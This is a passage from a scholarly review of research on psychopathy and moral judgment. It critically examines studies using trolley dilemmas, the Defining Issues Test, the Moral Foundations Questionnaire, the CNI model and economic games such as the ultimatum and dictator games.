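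These cases undermine the usual interpretation of Blair's study. His psychopathic patients failed because they said that harmless acts would be wrong even with permission. Ordinary people say the same about widows eating fish or bad table manners, and nobody concludes that they cannot understand morality. The psychopathic men also seldom mentioned the victim when they explained why an act was wrong. This result is more telling because it suggests they had learned the rule but missed the reason for it. However, it comes from ten men, and the forced-choice task could not check it because performance on that task did not depend on the prisoners' reasons.

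## Moral dilemmas, moral reasons and moral values

The moral/conventional task mainly shows whether someone knows the obvious answers. Psychologists have also given people with psychopathic traits harder problems, on which ordinary people disagree, and asked which reasons and values matter to them. If feeling for others shapes moral judgment, people who feel less for others should answer differently.

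### How the tests work

In a sacrificial dilemma, you must decide whether to harm one person to save several. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, you can flip a switch to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. The number of deaths is the same, but most people find flipping the switch more acceptable than pushing the man.

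Researchers call harm through direct physical contact "personal" and more remote harm "impersonal". They call the choice to sacrifice one person "utilitarian", after the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. They call refusing "deontological", after theories based on duties, such as the duty not to kill. A common explanation for the different responses to the two trolley cases is that people recoil from physically hurting someone. Marshall and colleagues point out that, if so, psychopathic people should recoil less and push more often.

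The Defining Issues Test measures moral reasons and is based on Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages. One of its five stories is about Heinz, who can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Participants say what he should do, but their score depends on which considerations they rank as most important. People at the lowest level think about whether Heinz will go to jail, and people at the middle level think about his good intentions or what the authorities expect. Most people never reach the highest level, called postconventional, where people appeal to general principles. Someone at this level may say that Heinz should steal the drug because a life matters more than a law, or that he shouldn't because everyone depends on laws being kept.

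The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much people care about five things: preventing harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In one part, respondents rate how relevant certain considerations, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, are to their judgments of right and wrong. In the other, they rate how much they agree with moral statements. There are no correct answers, and caring little about purity is not in itself a moral deficit.

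### Two studies of offenders

The first of two small studies of offenders found nothing unusual about psychopathic men's answers to dilemmas. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 men without convictions. All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones, and their answers did not differ significantly. In a stressful test, the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other men but not in the psychopathic men. Cima and colleagues concluded that people don't need normal emotional responses to judge moral dilemmas.

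That conclusion is too strong for groups of this size. Cima and colleagues included eleven dilemmas in which a personal harm would benefit other people. The psychopathic men were more willing than the others to cause the harm in eight of them, and in four the gap was 20 to 40%. The question was also "Would you ...?", so the men said what they would do, not whether it would be right, and their answers are poor evidence that psychopaths know right from wrong.

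Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues (2012), in *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy*, did find a difference. They compared 24 American prisoners who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R with 24 who scored 20 or less, and split the psychopathic men into a less anxious half and a more anxious half. The table shows how many of the proposed acts the men in each group said they would commit.

| Group | Impersonal acts | Personal acts | Personal acts that kill one to save several |
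|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic, low anxiety (12 men) | 73% | 58% | 74% |
| Psychopathic, high anxiety (12 men) | 79% | 49% | 63% |
| Not psychopathic (24 men) | 59% | 46% | 61% |

Both psychopathic groups accepted significantly more impersonal acts than the other prisoners, but only the less anxious psychopathic group accepted significantly more personal ones. Low anxiety alone does not explain this, because more and less anxious men without psychopathy gave almost identical answers. The result fits the idea that primary psychopathy, the callous form with low anxiety, weakens the usual reluctance to hurt someone directly.

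The impersonal acts are harder to interpret because some of them involved breaking a rule for personal gain, such as lying on a tax return to save money. A person who says they would do that is being selfish, and their answer doesn't show whether they put the greater good above moral rules.

The evidence about anxiety is also weaker than it looks. The two psychopathic groups did not differ significantly in an ordinary comparison of their answers to the dilemmas about killing one person to save several. Koenigs and colleagues then used another test, which came close to significance (*p* = 0.07). When they compared the least anxious third with the most anxious third, they found a significant difference (*p* = 0.01). Both results match what one gets by treating every answer as if it came from a different man, although each man gave ten. Someone who would kill one person to save several in one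 story will probably do so in the next, so ten answers from one man are much weaker evidence than single answers from ten men.

The two studies may not disagree. On personal dilemmas, Koenigs and colleagues' psychopathic men, taken together, differed from the other prisoners by about 0.5 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 1.0. The Dutch offender groups were so small that their result fits any true difference from about −0.6 to 0.7. A modest difference of 0.3 would fit both studies.

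### Callous students and the greater good

The best-known evidence that psychopathic people are more utilitarian comes from a study of students. In *The mismeasure of morals*, Bartels and Pizarro (2011) gave them a set of dilemmas and several personality questionnaires. Students who favored sacrifice more scored higher on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and the belief that life is meaningless. Marshall and colleagues report a sample of 208 undergraduates and a correlation of 0.38 between favoring sacrifice and psychopathy, which is large for this field.

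At face value, this means that the callous students came closest to utilitarian theory. Some researchers had argued that the utilitarian answer is correct and that people who reject it are making a mistake. *The mismeasure of morals* instead questions a method by which people with antisocial traits score best. This is a good objection to the test, but it does not refute utilitarianism, because a theory can be true even if unpleasant people agree with it for bad reasons.

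The result for Machiavellianism adds little, because part of the Mach-IV concerns utilitarian morality. The scale also seems to miss patient schemers, who might answer quite differently because they would consider how their answers looked to the researcher.

### The meta-analysis and its coding

Marshall and colleagues combined 23 studies of dilemmas and moral reasoning, with 4,376 participants in 27 samples. They analyzed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire separately.

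| Result | Correlation with psychopathy | Number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas and reasoning together | 0.14 | 27 |
| Sacrificial dilemmas (positive means more sacrifice) | 0.16 | 17 |
| Moral reasoning (positive means less advanced) | 0.10, not significant | 11 |
| Postconventional reasons on the Defining Issues Test | −0.22 | 5 |
| Self-interested reasons on the Defining Issues Test | 0.11 | 2 |
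| Concern about harm | −0.26 | 6 |
| Published studies of dilemmas and reasoning | 0.18 | 20 |
| Unpublished studies of dilemmas and reasoning | 0.03, not significant | 7 |

The interval for the overall correlation runs from 0.06 to 0.22. Marshall and colleagues take this as evidence against a pronounced moral deficit, and they are right that a correlation of this size could not support one. A more basic problem is that the overall figure counts the utilitarian answer as a sign of abnormal judgment. A participant who says she would flip the switch to save five people counts toward a deficit, just like one who thinks only of jail in the Heinz story.

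The utilitarian answer is often not unusual. When 672 Dutch adults answered Cima and colleagues' dilemmas online, they accepted on average 75% of the impersonal harms and 37% of the personal ones. Under this coding, the majority's answer to impersonal dilemmas therefore counts as abnormal. Utilitarians would say the majority is right, but whether it is right is a question for moral philosophy.

The combined correlation depends heavily on how responses to dilemmas are coded. If a utilitarian reversed the coding, so that accepting the sacrifice counted as good judgment, the correlation for dilemmas would change from 0.16 to −0.16, while the one for reasoning would stay at 0.10. The average, weighted by number of samples, would then be about −0.06, and psychopathic people would appear to have slightly better moral judgment than others. It is therefore safer to ignore the combined figure and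 look at dilemmas and reasoning separately.

The gap between published and unpublished studies suggests that researchers had trouble publishing null results, or didn't try. However, the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.06), and two other checks found no clear bias. Five of the seven unpublished samples had taken only tests of moral reasoning, for which the correlation was weaker, so the kind of test may explain part of the gap.

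Results also varied a lot within each kind of test. As with empathy, they depended heavily on the measure of psychopathy. For dilemmas, the correlation was 0.30 in studies that used the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale but only 0.06 in those that used the Levenson scale. For the PCL-R, it was 0.19, which was not significant and came from just the two offender studies described above.

Some sets of dilemmas also measure moral judgment unreliably. In *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment*, Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017) gave dilemmas to 191 students and found almost no link between their answers and psychopathic traits. But the students' answers to different dilemmas barely correlated with each other. The reliability of the ten personal dilemmas was only 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the psychopathy questionnaire had a reliability of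 0.9, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.19. A null result from such a test is therefore weak evidence that psychopathy makes no difference.

### Why people accept the sacrifice

A person might be willing to push the man off the bridge for several reasons. She may care a lot about saving five lives, not mind breaking the rule against killing, or simply prefer doing something to doing nothing. Standard dilemmas can't separate these reasons because all three lead to the same answer.

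The CNI model (for consequences, norms and inaction) separates these three influences by using four versions of each dilemma. In two of them, a moral norm forbids the act. Pushing the man would save five lives in one version but only spare five people some bruises in the other. In the remaining two, a norm requires the act. For example, a lifeguard is supposed to swim out to a man in trouble. In one version the lifeguard would only miss his lunch break, but in the other he would leave ten children unwatched in rough water.

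The model describes each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability *C*, the person does whatever has the better consequences. If consequences don't decide the answer, she follows the norm with probability *N*. If the norm doesn't decide it either, she does nothing with probability *I* and acts with probability 1 − *I*. When a norm forbids an act whose benefits exceed its costs, she can therefore end up acting in two ways: because of the consequences, or because neither consequences nor norms decided the matter and she leans toward action. The probability is

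*P*(act) = *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

Suppose *C* is 0.2 and both *N* and *I* are 0.5. The probability that she pushes the man is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40. If *N* falls to 0.2, the probability rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.52. She looks more utilitarian, although she cares no more about the five lives than before. Raising *C* to 0.36 or lowering *I* to 0.2 would also bring the probability to 0.52, but her responses to the other versions of the dilemma would show which parameter had changed.

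| Version of the dilemma | Starting values | Weaker norms (*N* = 0.2) | More weight on consequences (*C* = 0.36) | Less reluctance to act (*I* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the act, benefits exceed costs | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Norm forbids the act, costs exceed benefits | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Norm requires the act, benefits exceed costs | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
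| Norm requires the act, costs exceed benefits | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

Only the first row is a standard sacrificial dilemma. A person who cares more about consequences is less likely to push the man when his death would only spare others a few bruises. A person with weaker norms is more likely to push him and less likely to rescue the swimmer. Researchers estimate *C*, *N* and *I* by finding the values that best fit people's answers to all four versions.

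Luke, Neumann and Gawronski (2021) applied this model to 443 people in a preregistered study, *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*. People with stronger psychopathic traits were less sensitive to moral norms, and this was linked specifically to the interpersonal and affective traits. Psychopathic traits had no reliable link with sensitivity to consequences or with a preference for inaction.

Other studies mostly agree that psychopathy is associated with weaker sensitivity to moral norms. In *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths*, a study of 869 people in China, psychopathy correlated 0.12 with accepting sacrifices under the usual scoring. When a related method scored deontological and utilitarian tendencies separately, psychopathy correlated −0.15 with the deontological tendency and almost not at all (−0.02) with the utilitarian one. *New scientific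 findings provide a deeper understanding of how psychopathic traits influence moral decisions* (Dolan, 2023) reports on Paruzel-Czachura and Farny's study of 702 Polish participants. All the psychopathy scores in that study were associated with weaker sensitivity to norms, and most with less reluctance to act. Only fearless dominance was associated with greater sensitivity to consequences.

*Beyond Trolleyology* finds that the link between psychopathy and lower sensitivity to moral norms is very robust across studies, but the link with sensitivity to consequences is not. In several samples of American and British online workers, people high in psychopathy were also less sensitive to consequences, but in other samples they were not. People with these traits accept slightly more sacrifices because they give less weight to the rule against harming someone. The findings don't support the view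 that psychopaths are unemotional utilitarians who see past other people's squeamishness.

Careless answers could produce some of this pattern. In the model, someone who answers at random has a *C* and an *N* of zero. Random answers to a psychopathy questionnaire also tend to give an above-average score, because most people reject most of the callous statements. A few inattentive participants could therefore create the link that some of the online studies found between psychopathy and insensitivity to both consequences and norms. This explains Luke and colleagues' result less well, because careless answers should have lowered sensitivity to consequences too.

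A low *N* also does not explain why norms have little influence. Someone may not know the norm, may reject it, or may accept it but decide on other grounds. *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* offers some evidence that emotion is involved. It found that alexithymia, difficulty recognizing one's own feelings, partly accounted for the link between psychopathy and weaker concern about avoiding harm.

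### The callous traits in offenders

Hauser, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Rational, emotional, or both*, found that offenders with higher scores for callousness accepted fewer sacrifices, the opposite of what we would expect if a lack of feeling made people readier to sacrifice someone. The 60 German offenders in the study rated how acceptable each sacrifice was and how likely they would be to make it. All the dilemmas in the analysis involved personal harm. After some dilemmas, the men saw emotional faces and had to guess the victim's sex or say which emotion they had probably caused.

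The men's total PCL-R scores were unrelated to their answers. But when the analysis included all four facets of the checklist together with age and IQ, men who scored higher on the affective facet, which covers callousness and shallow emotion, were less willing to make the sacrifice (coefficient −0.44). Men who scored higher on the interpersonal facet, which covers charm and deceit, were more willing (0.29).

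One possible reason is that a callous person doesn't care much about the five people on the track either. Sacrificial dilemmas require a choice between helping several people and not hurting one, and someone indifferent to all six has little reason to get involved. This would fit the studies in which psychopathic people were less sensitive to both consequences and norms.

However, the finding is too fragile to support strong conclusions. The two facets correlated at 0.64, and the interpersonal facet on its own was practically unrelated to the men's choices, with correlations between 0.00 and 0.05. Its positive coefficient appeared only after adjustment for the other facets. The affective facet's simple correlations with choices were negative but small, from −0.13 to −0.22. Hauser and colleagues also ran 17 models on the same 60 men, which raised the odds of a significant result arising by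 chance.

The result also conflicts with Luke and colleagues' study, in which people with more callous traits gave less weight to moral norms, which should lead them to accept more sacrifices. That study used a larger sample and a better method, but Hauser and colleagues studied people with more severe traits. No one seems to have given the CNI dilemmas to a large group of prisoners with PCL-R scores, which could settle the matter.

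Psychopathic people may judge sacrifices differently, or they may just be readier to make them. According to *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013), people with strong psychopathic traits differ in what they would choose to do but not in what they judge acceptable. If so, answers to the "Would you ...?" questions in the two earlier offender studies are weak evidence about moral judgment. Hauser and colleagues' results give little support for this split, because the interpersonal facet's coefficients for choices and judgments were nearly the same (0.29 and 0.25), although only the first was significant.

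### Moral reasons and intelligence

Early research on psychopathy and Kohlberg's stages produced conflicting results. Koenigs and colleagues list two studies from the 1970s in which psychopathic people reasoned at a lower level than others, one in which they reasoned at a higher level, and two from the 1980s that found no significant difference. Later evidence leans toward a small deficit. The meta-analysis found a modest correlation of −0.22 between psychopathy and postconventional reasoning, which is clearer than any result from the sacrificial dilemmas.

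In the student study by Marshall and colleagues, selfish and manipulative attitudes seemed to affect moral reasoning, while a lack of feeling in itself seemed to matter little. Students with high scores for primary psychopathy on the Levenson scale gave less weight to principles (*r* = −0.29) and more to self-interest. That scale asks about selfish and manipulative attitudes, and someone who endorses those will think of Heinz's self-interest too. Scores on the coldheartedness scale of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory were almost unrelated to the students' reasons (−0.08 for principles).

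The test can also fail to detect people who use moral language without meaning it. Participants rank reasons that the researchers wrote, so they only have to recognize a good reason, not think of one. Anna, for example, could easily rank "people should not suffer for what others did" above "the manager may find out" even if she would not have thought of the first reason on her own.

Some psychologists suspect that tests of moral reasoning mainly measure verbal ability, but adjusting for verbal intelligence only changed the students' correlation between moral reasoning and primary psychopathy from −0.29 to −0.26. Students at a private university all read well, though, so this result is weak evidence about prisoners. Hauser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which IQ entirely accounted for the weaker moral reasoning of highly psychopathic people. In another study in the meta-analysis,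 Pennuto's unpublished dissertation on 29 violent offenders, men with more callous traits appealed to advanced moral reasons more often, while men with more of the other psychopathic traits did so less often.

Researchers have also dealt with intelligence unevenly in studies of dilemmas. Cima and colleagues had IQ scores for only 20 of their 37 offenders, with averages of 82 for the psychopathic men and 93 for the others. In Koenigs and colleagues' study, the psychopathic groups averaged 97 and 98 and the other prisoners 104, a difference that was not significant in groups of that size. Hauser and colleagues adjusted for IQ, but the meta-analysis did not examine it.

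Low intelligence is nevertheless an unlikely explanation for accepting more sacrifices. Hauser and colleagues cite several studies in which people with better working memory gave more utilitarian answers. If that holds for offenders, lower intelligence would hide a link between psychopathy and sacrifice instead of creating one. But in the part of their own study that asked about the victim's emotions after each choice, the more intelligent offenders were less willing to make the sacrifice (*r* = −0.22).

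### What people say they value

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire gives the most consistent results of the three tests. People with stronger psychopathic traits cared less about harm (−0.26), fairness (−0.17), purity (−0.15) and authority (−0.14). The correlation with loyalty (−0.07) was not significant. Marshall and colleagues say that the correlation for harm was not significantly stronger than the others, but its interval, from −0.31 to −0.21, does not overlap with those for purity and loyalty, so a particular lack of concern about harm seems likely.

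It is less clear that this adds anything to the evidence about empathy. The correlation is almost the same as the −0.29 that Burghart and Mier found for empathic concern, and the questions are similar. Someone who says on one questionnaire that other people's misfortunes don't bother him will probably say on another that suffering is not very relevant to right and wrong. The result shows that people's stated values tend to match their stated feelings, but not that one causes the other.

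Caring less about harm also doesn't necessarily lead to worse moral judgments. Gay, Vitacco and colleagues (2018), in *Relations among psychopathy, moral competence, and moral intuitions*, tested 121 students and 205 other adults. Those with higher psychopathy scores were less concerned about harm and fairness in both groups, but did no worse on a test of moral judgment. These were ordinary people, so the result may not hold for those with severe psychopathic traits.

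Abstract questions about values may miss how people react to particular acts. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Psychopathic traits predict moral judgements in five moral domains*, therefore asked 225 Chinese students and 219 detainees about everyday wrongs, such as throwing plastic bottles at zoo animals or jumping the line in a canteen. Students with stronger psychopathic traits condemned the acts less severely in all five moral domains, but among detainees this held only for harm and loyalty.

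The students differed more in how strongly they condemned the acts than in whether they condemned them. On average, they called more than five of the six harmful acts wrong. Psychopathic traits predicted whether students called an act wrong only when the act was harmful. These traits were not linked to judgments about breaches of convention, such as reading a newspaper upside down on a park bench. Most of the students with psychopathic traits therefore seem to have known which acts were wrong but found them less serious.

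Ye and colleagues also asked how unpleasant each act made people feel. Once they accounted for these ratings, psychopathic traits no longer significantly predicted moral judgments in either group. This is some of the most direct evidence for the view that weaker feelings lead to milder judgments. But the same people rated the same acts twice, on similar five-point scales, so the two ratings would correlate whatever the cause. Someone may find it unpleasant to read about throwing bottles at animals because they think it is seriously wrong.

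## Fair and unfair divisions of money

People with stronger psychopathic traits say on questionnaires that fairness matters slightly less to them. Economic games are a tougher test because a fair player usually has to give up money. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, such as whether the other player can retaliate, and see whether people stay fair.

### Four games

Suppose a researcher gives Anna 10 euros to share with Ben. In the *dictator game*, she alone decides how much he gets. Someone who cared only about money would keep everything, but on average people give away about 30%, according to Osumi (2019), in *Mediating role of attenuated physiological arousal*.

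In the *ultimatum game*, Anna offers Ben a share of a sum of money, and he accepts or rejects it. If he rejects it, neither of them gets anything. *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders* reports that proposers like Anna usually offer 30 to 50% of the sum, and that responders like Ben tend to reject offers below about 30%, although someone who cared only about money would accept even a single euro.

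In the *trust game*, Anna can give Ben some or all of her money. The researcher multiplies that amount, for example by four, and Ben decides how much to return. If Anna gives all 10 of her euros and Ben returns 15 of the 40 he receives, both gain. If he returns nothing, she loses her 10 euros.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They might earn 3 euros each if both cooperate and 1 euro each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 euros and the other nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both reason this way, they end up with 1 euro each instead of 3. When they play several rounds, each can punish the other for defecting.

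### Being behind and being ahead

Two people can reject the same unfair offer and still have very different attitudes to fairness. One may dislike inequality in general, while the other dislikes it only when someone else has more. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model that keeps these attitudes apart. If a player receives *x* and the other player receives *y*, the outcome is worth

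*x* − α(*y* − *x*) to a player who is behind, and

*x* − β(*x* − *y*) to a player who is ahead.

The number α measures how much being one unit behind bothers the player, and β measures how much being one unit ahead does. Fehr and Schmidt assume people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt*, a study of people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, uses a model of this kind and links its parameters to envy and guilt.

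Suppose Anna offers Ben 2 of 10 units. Accepting would leave him with 6 units less than her, so the offer is worth 2 − 6α to him. Rejecting it is worth 0 because both would then have nothing, so he accepts only if α is below 1/3. The same calculation gives a limit on α for other offers.

| Offer (out of 10) | How far behind the responder would be | The responder accepts if α is below |
|---|---|---|
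| 1 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | any value |

In the dictator game, only β matters, at least as long as Anna gives no more than half. If she gives *g* units, she keeps 10 − *g* and is 10 − 2*g* ahead. The result is worth

10 − *g* − β(10 − 2*g*) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)*g*

to her. If β is below 1/2, every unit she gives away makes her worse off, so she keeps everything. If β is above 1/2, she gives half.

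Real people often give something in between, so the model is only an approximation. It also includes only who ends up with what, so it doesn't distinguish Ben's dislike of having less from anger at Anna for insulting him. But it shows why gifts in the dictator game are better evidence than rejected low offers of whether someone minds unfairness to others. Rejecting a low offer shows how much he resents unfairness to himself, and even a person with no concern for others can resent that a great deal.

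### Responding to a low offer

Psychopathic people might accept low offers more often than others, because they are unemotional, or less often, because they are easily angered. Osumi and Ohira (2010), in *The positive side of psychopathy*, found that they accepted them more often. They gave 28 Japanese students 30 offers to split 1,000 yen. Half of the offers were even, and the rest were unfair, leaving the student with 100 to 300 yen. The 12 students with high scores for primary psychopathy on the Levenson scale accepted 43.8% of the unfair offers, and the 16 with low scores accepted 25.0%. Making students wait eight seconds before they could answer, instead of half a second, made no difference.

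Osumi and Ohira call the high scorers' choices rational because each offer supposedly came from a different person, so rejecting it could not teach the proposer to be fairer next time. But even the high scorers rejected more than half of the unfair offers. The stakes were also small, since the students received only 10% of their winnings. A student who rejected all 15 unfair offers lost 330 yen, and the difference between the groups was worth roughly 60 yen, less than a dollar.

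The low scorers sweated more after unfair offers than after fair ones, and the high scorers sweated about equally after both. This fits the idea that unfairness does not upset people with psychopathic traits. However, this difference between the groups was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07).

*Economic decision-making in psychopathy* (Koenigs, Kruepke and Newman, 2010) found the opposite among prisoners. Men in a Wisconsin prison responded to 19 offers to split $10 that supposedly came from inmates in another state, and they could spend their winnings at the prison canteen. The six psychopathic men with low anxiety accepted 63% of the $3 offers, 17% of the $2 offers and 10% of the $1 offers. The whole sample of 47 men accepted 83%, 56% and 52%, respectively. More than half of the 22 non-psychopathic men accepted every offer, as did four of the six psychopathic men with high anxiety,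 but none of the six with low anxiety did. Koenigs describes psychopaths in prison as quick to anger in a UW–Madison news release.

Each study found its effect in primary psychopathy and no significant effect in secondary psychopathy, but the two defined primary psychopathy differently. The Japanese students endorsed selfish and manipulative attitudes but were about as impulsive as the comparison group. The prisoners had scored at least 30 on the PCL-R, which is hard to do without many points for impulsive and antisocial behavior. Perhaps callousness on its own makes people accept low offers, while callousness combined with a short temper makes them reject them.

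*Bargaining with the devil* (Berg, Lilienfeld and Waldman, 2013) provides a test of this idea because the researchers measured several psychopathic traits separately. They asked 210 American students to imagine that someone had offered them 70%, 50%, 30% or 10% of $10. Nearly everyone accepted the first two offers and 76% rejected the last one, whatever their personality. Students were more evenly split on the 30% offer, which 45% rejected. Those with higher total psychopathy scores were somewhat more likely to reject it (*r* = 0.21). Of the three parts of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, self-centered impulsivity best predicted rejection, which supports the idea that a short temper plays a role.

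Other details count against it. Among the more coldhearted students, the impulsive ones were more likely to accept the offer, the opposite of what we would expect if the explanation were right. In the prison, the anxious psychopathic men also had PCL-R scores of 30 or more, yet they accepted low offers about as often as the non-psychopathic men.

Low anxiety is another possible explanation for the prisoners' rejections. Berg and colleagues found a slight link between rejecting the 30% offer and fearless dominance (*r* = 0.15), a trait that includes freedom from anxiety. But this link is too weak to explain the large difference in the prison.

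Results also conflict among students, so the difference between prisons and universities does not explain the conflict either. Osumi and Ohira tested students in Japan, and Berg and colleagues tested students in the United States, both with the Levenson scale. Students with more primary psychopathy accepted more unfair offers in the Japanese study but rejected the 30% offer slightly more often in the American one (*r* = 0.15). Among many other differences between the studies, the Japanese students saw a photograph of each proposer and received a little money, while the American students only imagined the offers.

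Chance probably explains much of the disagreement. With six men in a group, one man's temper can change the result a lot. Osumi and Ohira compared only high and low scorers chosen from 700 students, which exaggerates any link. The largest study found only a weak tendency to reject, and only for one offer. *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness* (Gong, Brazil and colleagues, 2019) describes another experiment with a similar result. People with stronger psychopathic traits punished unfair players more heavily, and their punishments correlated with how gratified they felt. On balance, psychopathic people seem to resent unfairness to themselves at least as much as others do.

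### The same rejections with different brain activity

Vieira, Almeida and colleagues (2013), in *Distinct neural activation patterns underlie economic decisions*, scanned the brains of 35 adults from the community while they played the ultimatum game. People with high and low psychopathy scores rejected unfair offers equally often. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region on the outer side of the frontal lobe, predicted the low scorers' decisions, while activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex predicted the high scorers' decisions.

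In her doctoral thesis, *Influence of psychopathic traits on social interaction patterns*, Vieira (2014) concludes that the low scorers rejected offers for being unfair, and the high scorers out of frustration at getting so little. An experiment described in the review *Video games as stimuli in neuroimaging studies* offers some support. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded when participants received unfair offers themselves, but not when they were playing on someone else's behalf, while the anterior insula responded in both cases.

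If Vieira is right, two people can reject the same offer, one for the sake of fairness and the other because he wanted more money. This is plausible, but the scans are weak evidence for it. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is active in many situations, so its activity does not prove that someone is frustrated. A more direct test would let people reject unfair offers made to a stranger. Those who cared about fairness would still reject some of them, while those who were only frustrated about their own money would have no reason to.

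*A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* also lists three studies in which psychopathic participants had less amygdala activity during unfair than fair treatment. Reviews of brain research on psychopathy have often left out null results for the amygdala, so these three positive findings deserve some caution.

### When the other player can say no

The clearest way to find out why someone makes fair offers is to remove the other player's power to reject them. Koenigs and colleagues had the prisoners make one offer in the ultimatum game and then divide another $10 in the dictator game. The six low-anxiety psychopathic men offered 52% on average in the ultimatum game, about the same as the other men, but gave only 25% in the dictator game. Only one of the six gave exactly half in the dictator game, compared with 16 of the 22 non-psychopathic men.

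These six men had a high α and a low β in the inequity model, meaning they minded getting less than others but did not much mind getting more. Their fair offers in the ultimatum game therefore look like a way to avoid rejection.

But a man who cared only about money should have offered less than half. The acceptance rates in the prison show how much a proposer would have earned on average from each offer.

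| Offer | Share of offers the prisoners accepted | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 98% | $4.90 |
| $4 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | 83% | $5.81 |
| $2 | 56% | $4.48 |
| $1 | 52% | $4.68 |

The most profitable offer was $3, but the psychopathic men could not know these acceptance rates and may have assumed that others would react as they did. They had accepted only 63% of the $3 offers they received. At that rate, a proposer who offers $3 earns $4.41 on average, less than the nearly certain $5 from an even split. Men who readily reject low offers therefore have a selfish reason to make fair ones. They may also have wanted to avoid the risk of rejection.

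Other studies confirm that people with psychopathic traits give less when the recipient cannot refuse the split. In Berg and colleagues' study, students playing the dictator game kept an average of $5.99 of an imaginary $10. Those who scored higher on primary psychopathy on the Levenson scale kept more (*r* = 0.31), as did those who scored higher on coldheartedness (*r* = 0.22). A student two standard deviations above average on primary psychopathy would keep about $7.20, which still leaves more than a quarter of the money for the other person.

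Osumi tested whether people with psychopathic traits respond less to the threat of punishment. The psychologist David Lykken had proposed that primary psychopaths break rules because they feel little fear of the consequences. If so, they should keep making unfair offers even when the other player can reject them. Osumi had 35 people choose between ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner, sometimes as dictators and sometimes in the ultimatum game. He measured how often they chose very unfair splits, which left the partner a tenth of the money or nothing.

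People with more primary psychopathy chose very unfair splits more often in both games. The threat of rejection reduced the average rate of these choices from 60% to 37%, and there was no sign that the reduction depended on psychopathy. With so few participants, however, the effect on someone one standard deviation above average on psychopathy could still have been about a third smaller or larger than average.

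Osumi also measured how much participants sweated before they chose. Those who scored low on primary psychopathy sweated more before making very unfair offers if the partner could reject them, which looks like nervousness. High scorers did not, but they too avoided such offers more when the partner could reject them, so they seem to have adjusted their behavior without the bodily signs of worry.

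The weaker skin response also did little to explain why high scorers made more unfair offers under threat. It explained their choices better in the dictator game, where they could not be punished. This fits poorly with Lykken's theory, because fear of punishment should matter most when punishment is possible. A lack of guilt or sympathy would fit the result better, but the skin response cannot confirm that explanation.

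### Friends, strangers and another university

People may also be fair because they will meet the other person again. To test this, 348 Japanese students imagined dividing 1,000 yen with a friend or with an unknown student they would never meet again. In both the dictator game and the ultimatum game, they made one offer to each recipient. The table compares the average offers with those expected from a student two standard deviations above average on primary psychopathy.

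| Imagined situation | Average offer | Expected offer with high primary psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, stranger | 372 yen | 263 yen |
| Dictator game, friend | 462 yen | 437 yen |
| Ultimatum game, stranger | 493 yen | 457 yen |
| Ultimatum game, friend | 500 yen | 489 yen |

High scorers were clearly less generous only toward a stranger who could not reject the offer. Most of the difference disappeared if the recipient could reject the offer or was a friend, and among friends it was no longer significant. High scorers may have been thinking about consequences, since an offended friend can retaliate later, but they may also have liked their friends. The dictator game cannot distinguish affection from a concern to stay on good terms, and the students only imagined the friends and the money.

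*Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games* (Gillespie, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) tested the psychologist Linda Mealey's theory that primary psychopaths cheat whomever they deal with, while secondary psychopaths cheat or cooperate depending on the circumstances. Gillespie and colleagues therefore expected people with secondary traits to be fair to their own group and selfish toward outsiders. They had 60 students at the University of Birmingham divide £10 with people who supposedly attended either Birmingham or the University of Manchester.

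Students with high secondary psychopathy scores offered less to the Manchester students than to their own group in both games, while students with low scores treated the two groups about equally. This supports Mealey's view of secondary psychopathy. However, the average student's bias was small, at 18 pence in each game. The larger Japanese study also found no link between secondary psychopathy and how differently people treated strangers and friends, perhaps because the strangers were from the participants' own university and so were not rivals.

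In Birmingham, Gillespie and colleagues found that primary psychopathy made no significant difference to offers. This is weak evidence against a link, because they split a small sample into high and low scorers. If the true correlation were 0.31, as Berg and colleagues found among students, the study would have had only about an even chance of detecting it. In addition, 50 of the 60 participants were women, and their psychopathy scores were rather low.

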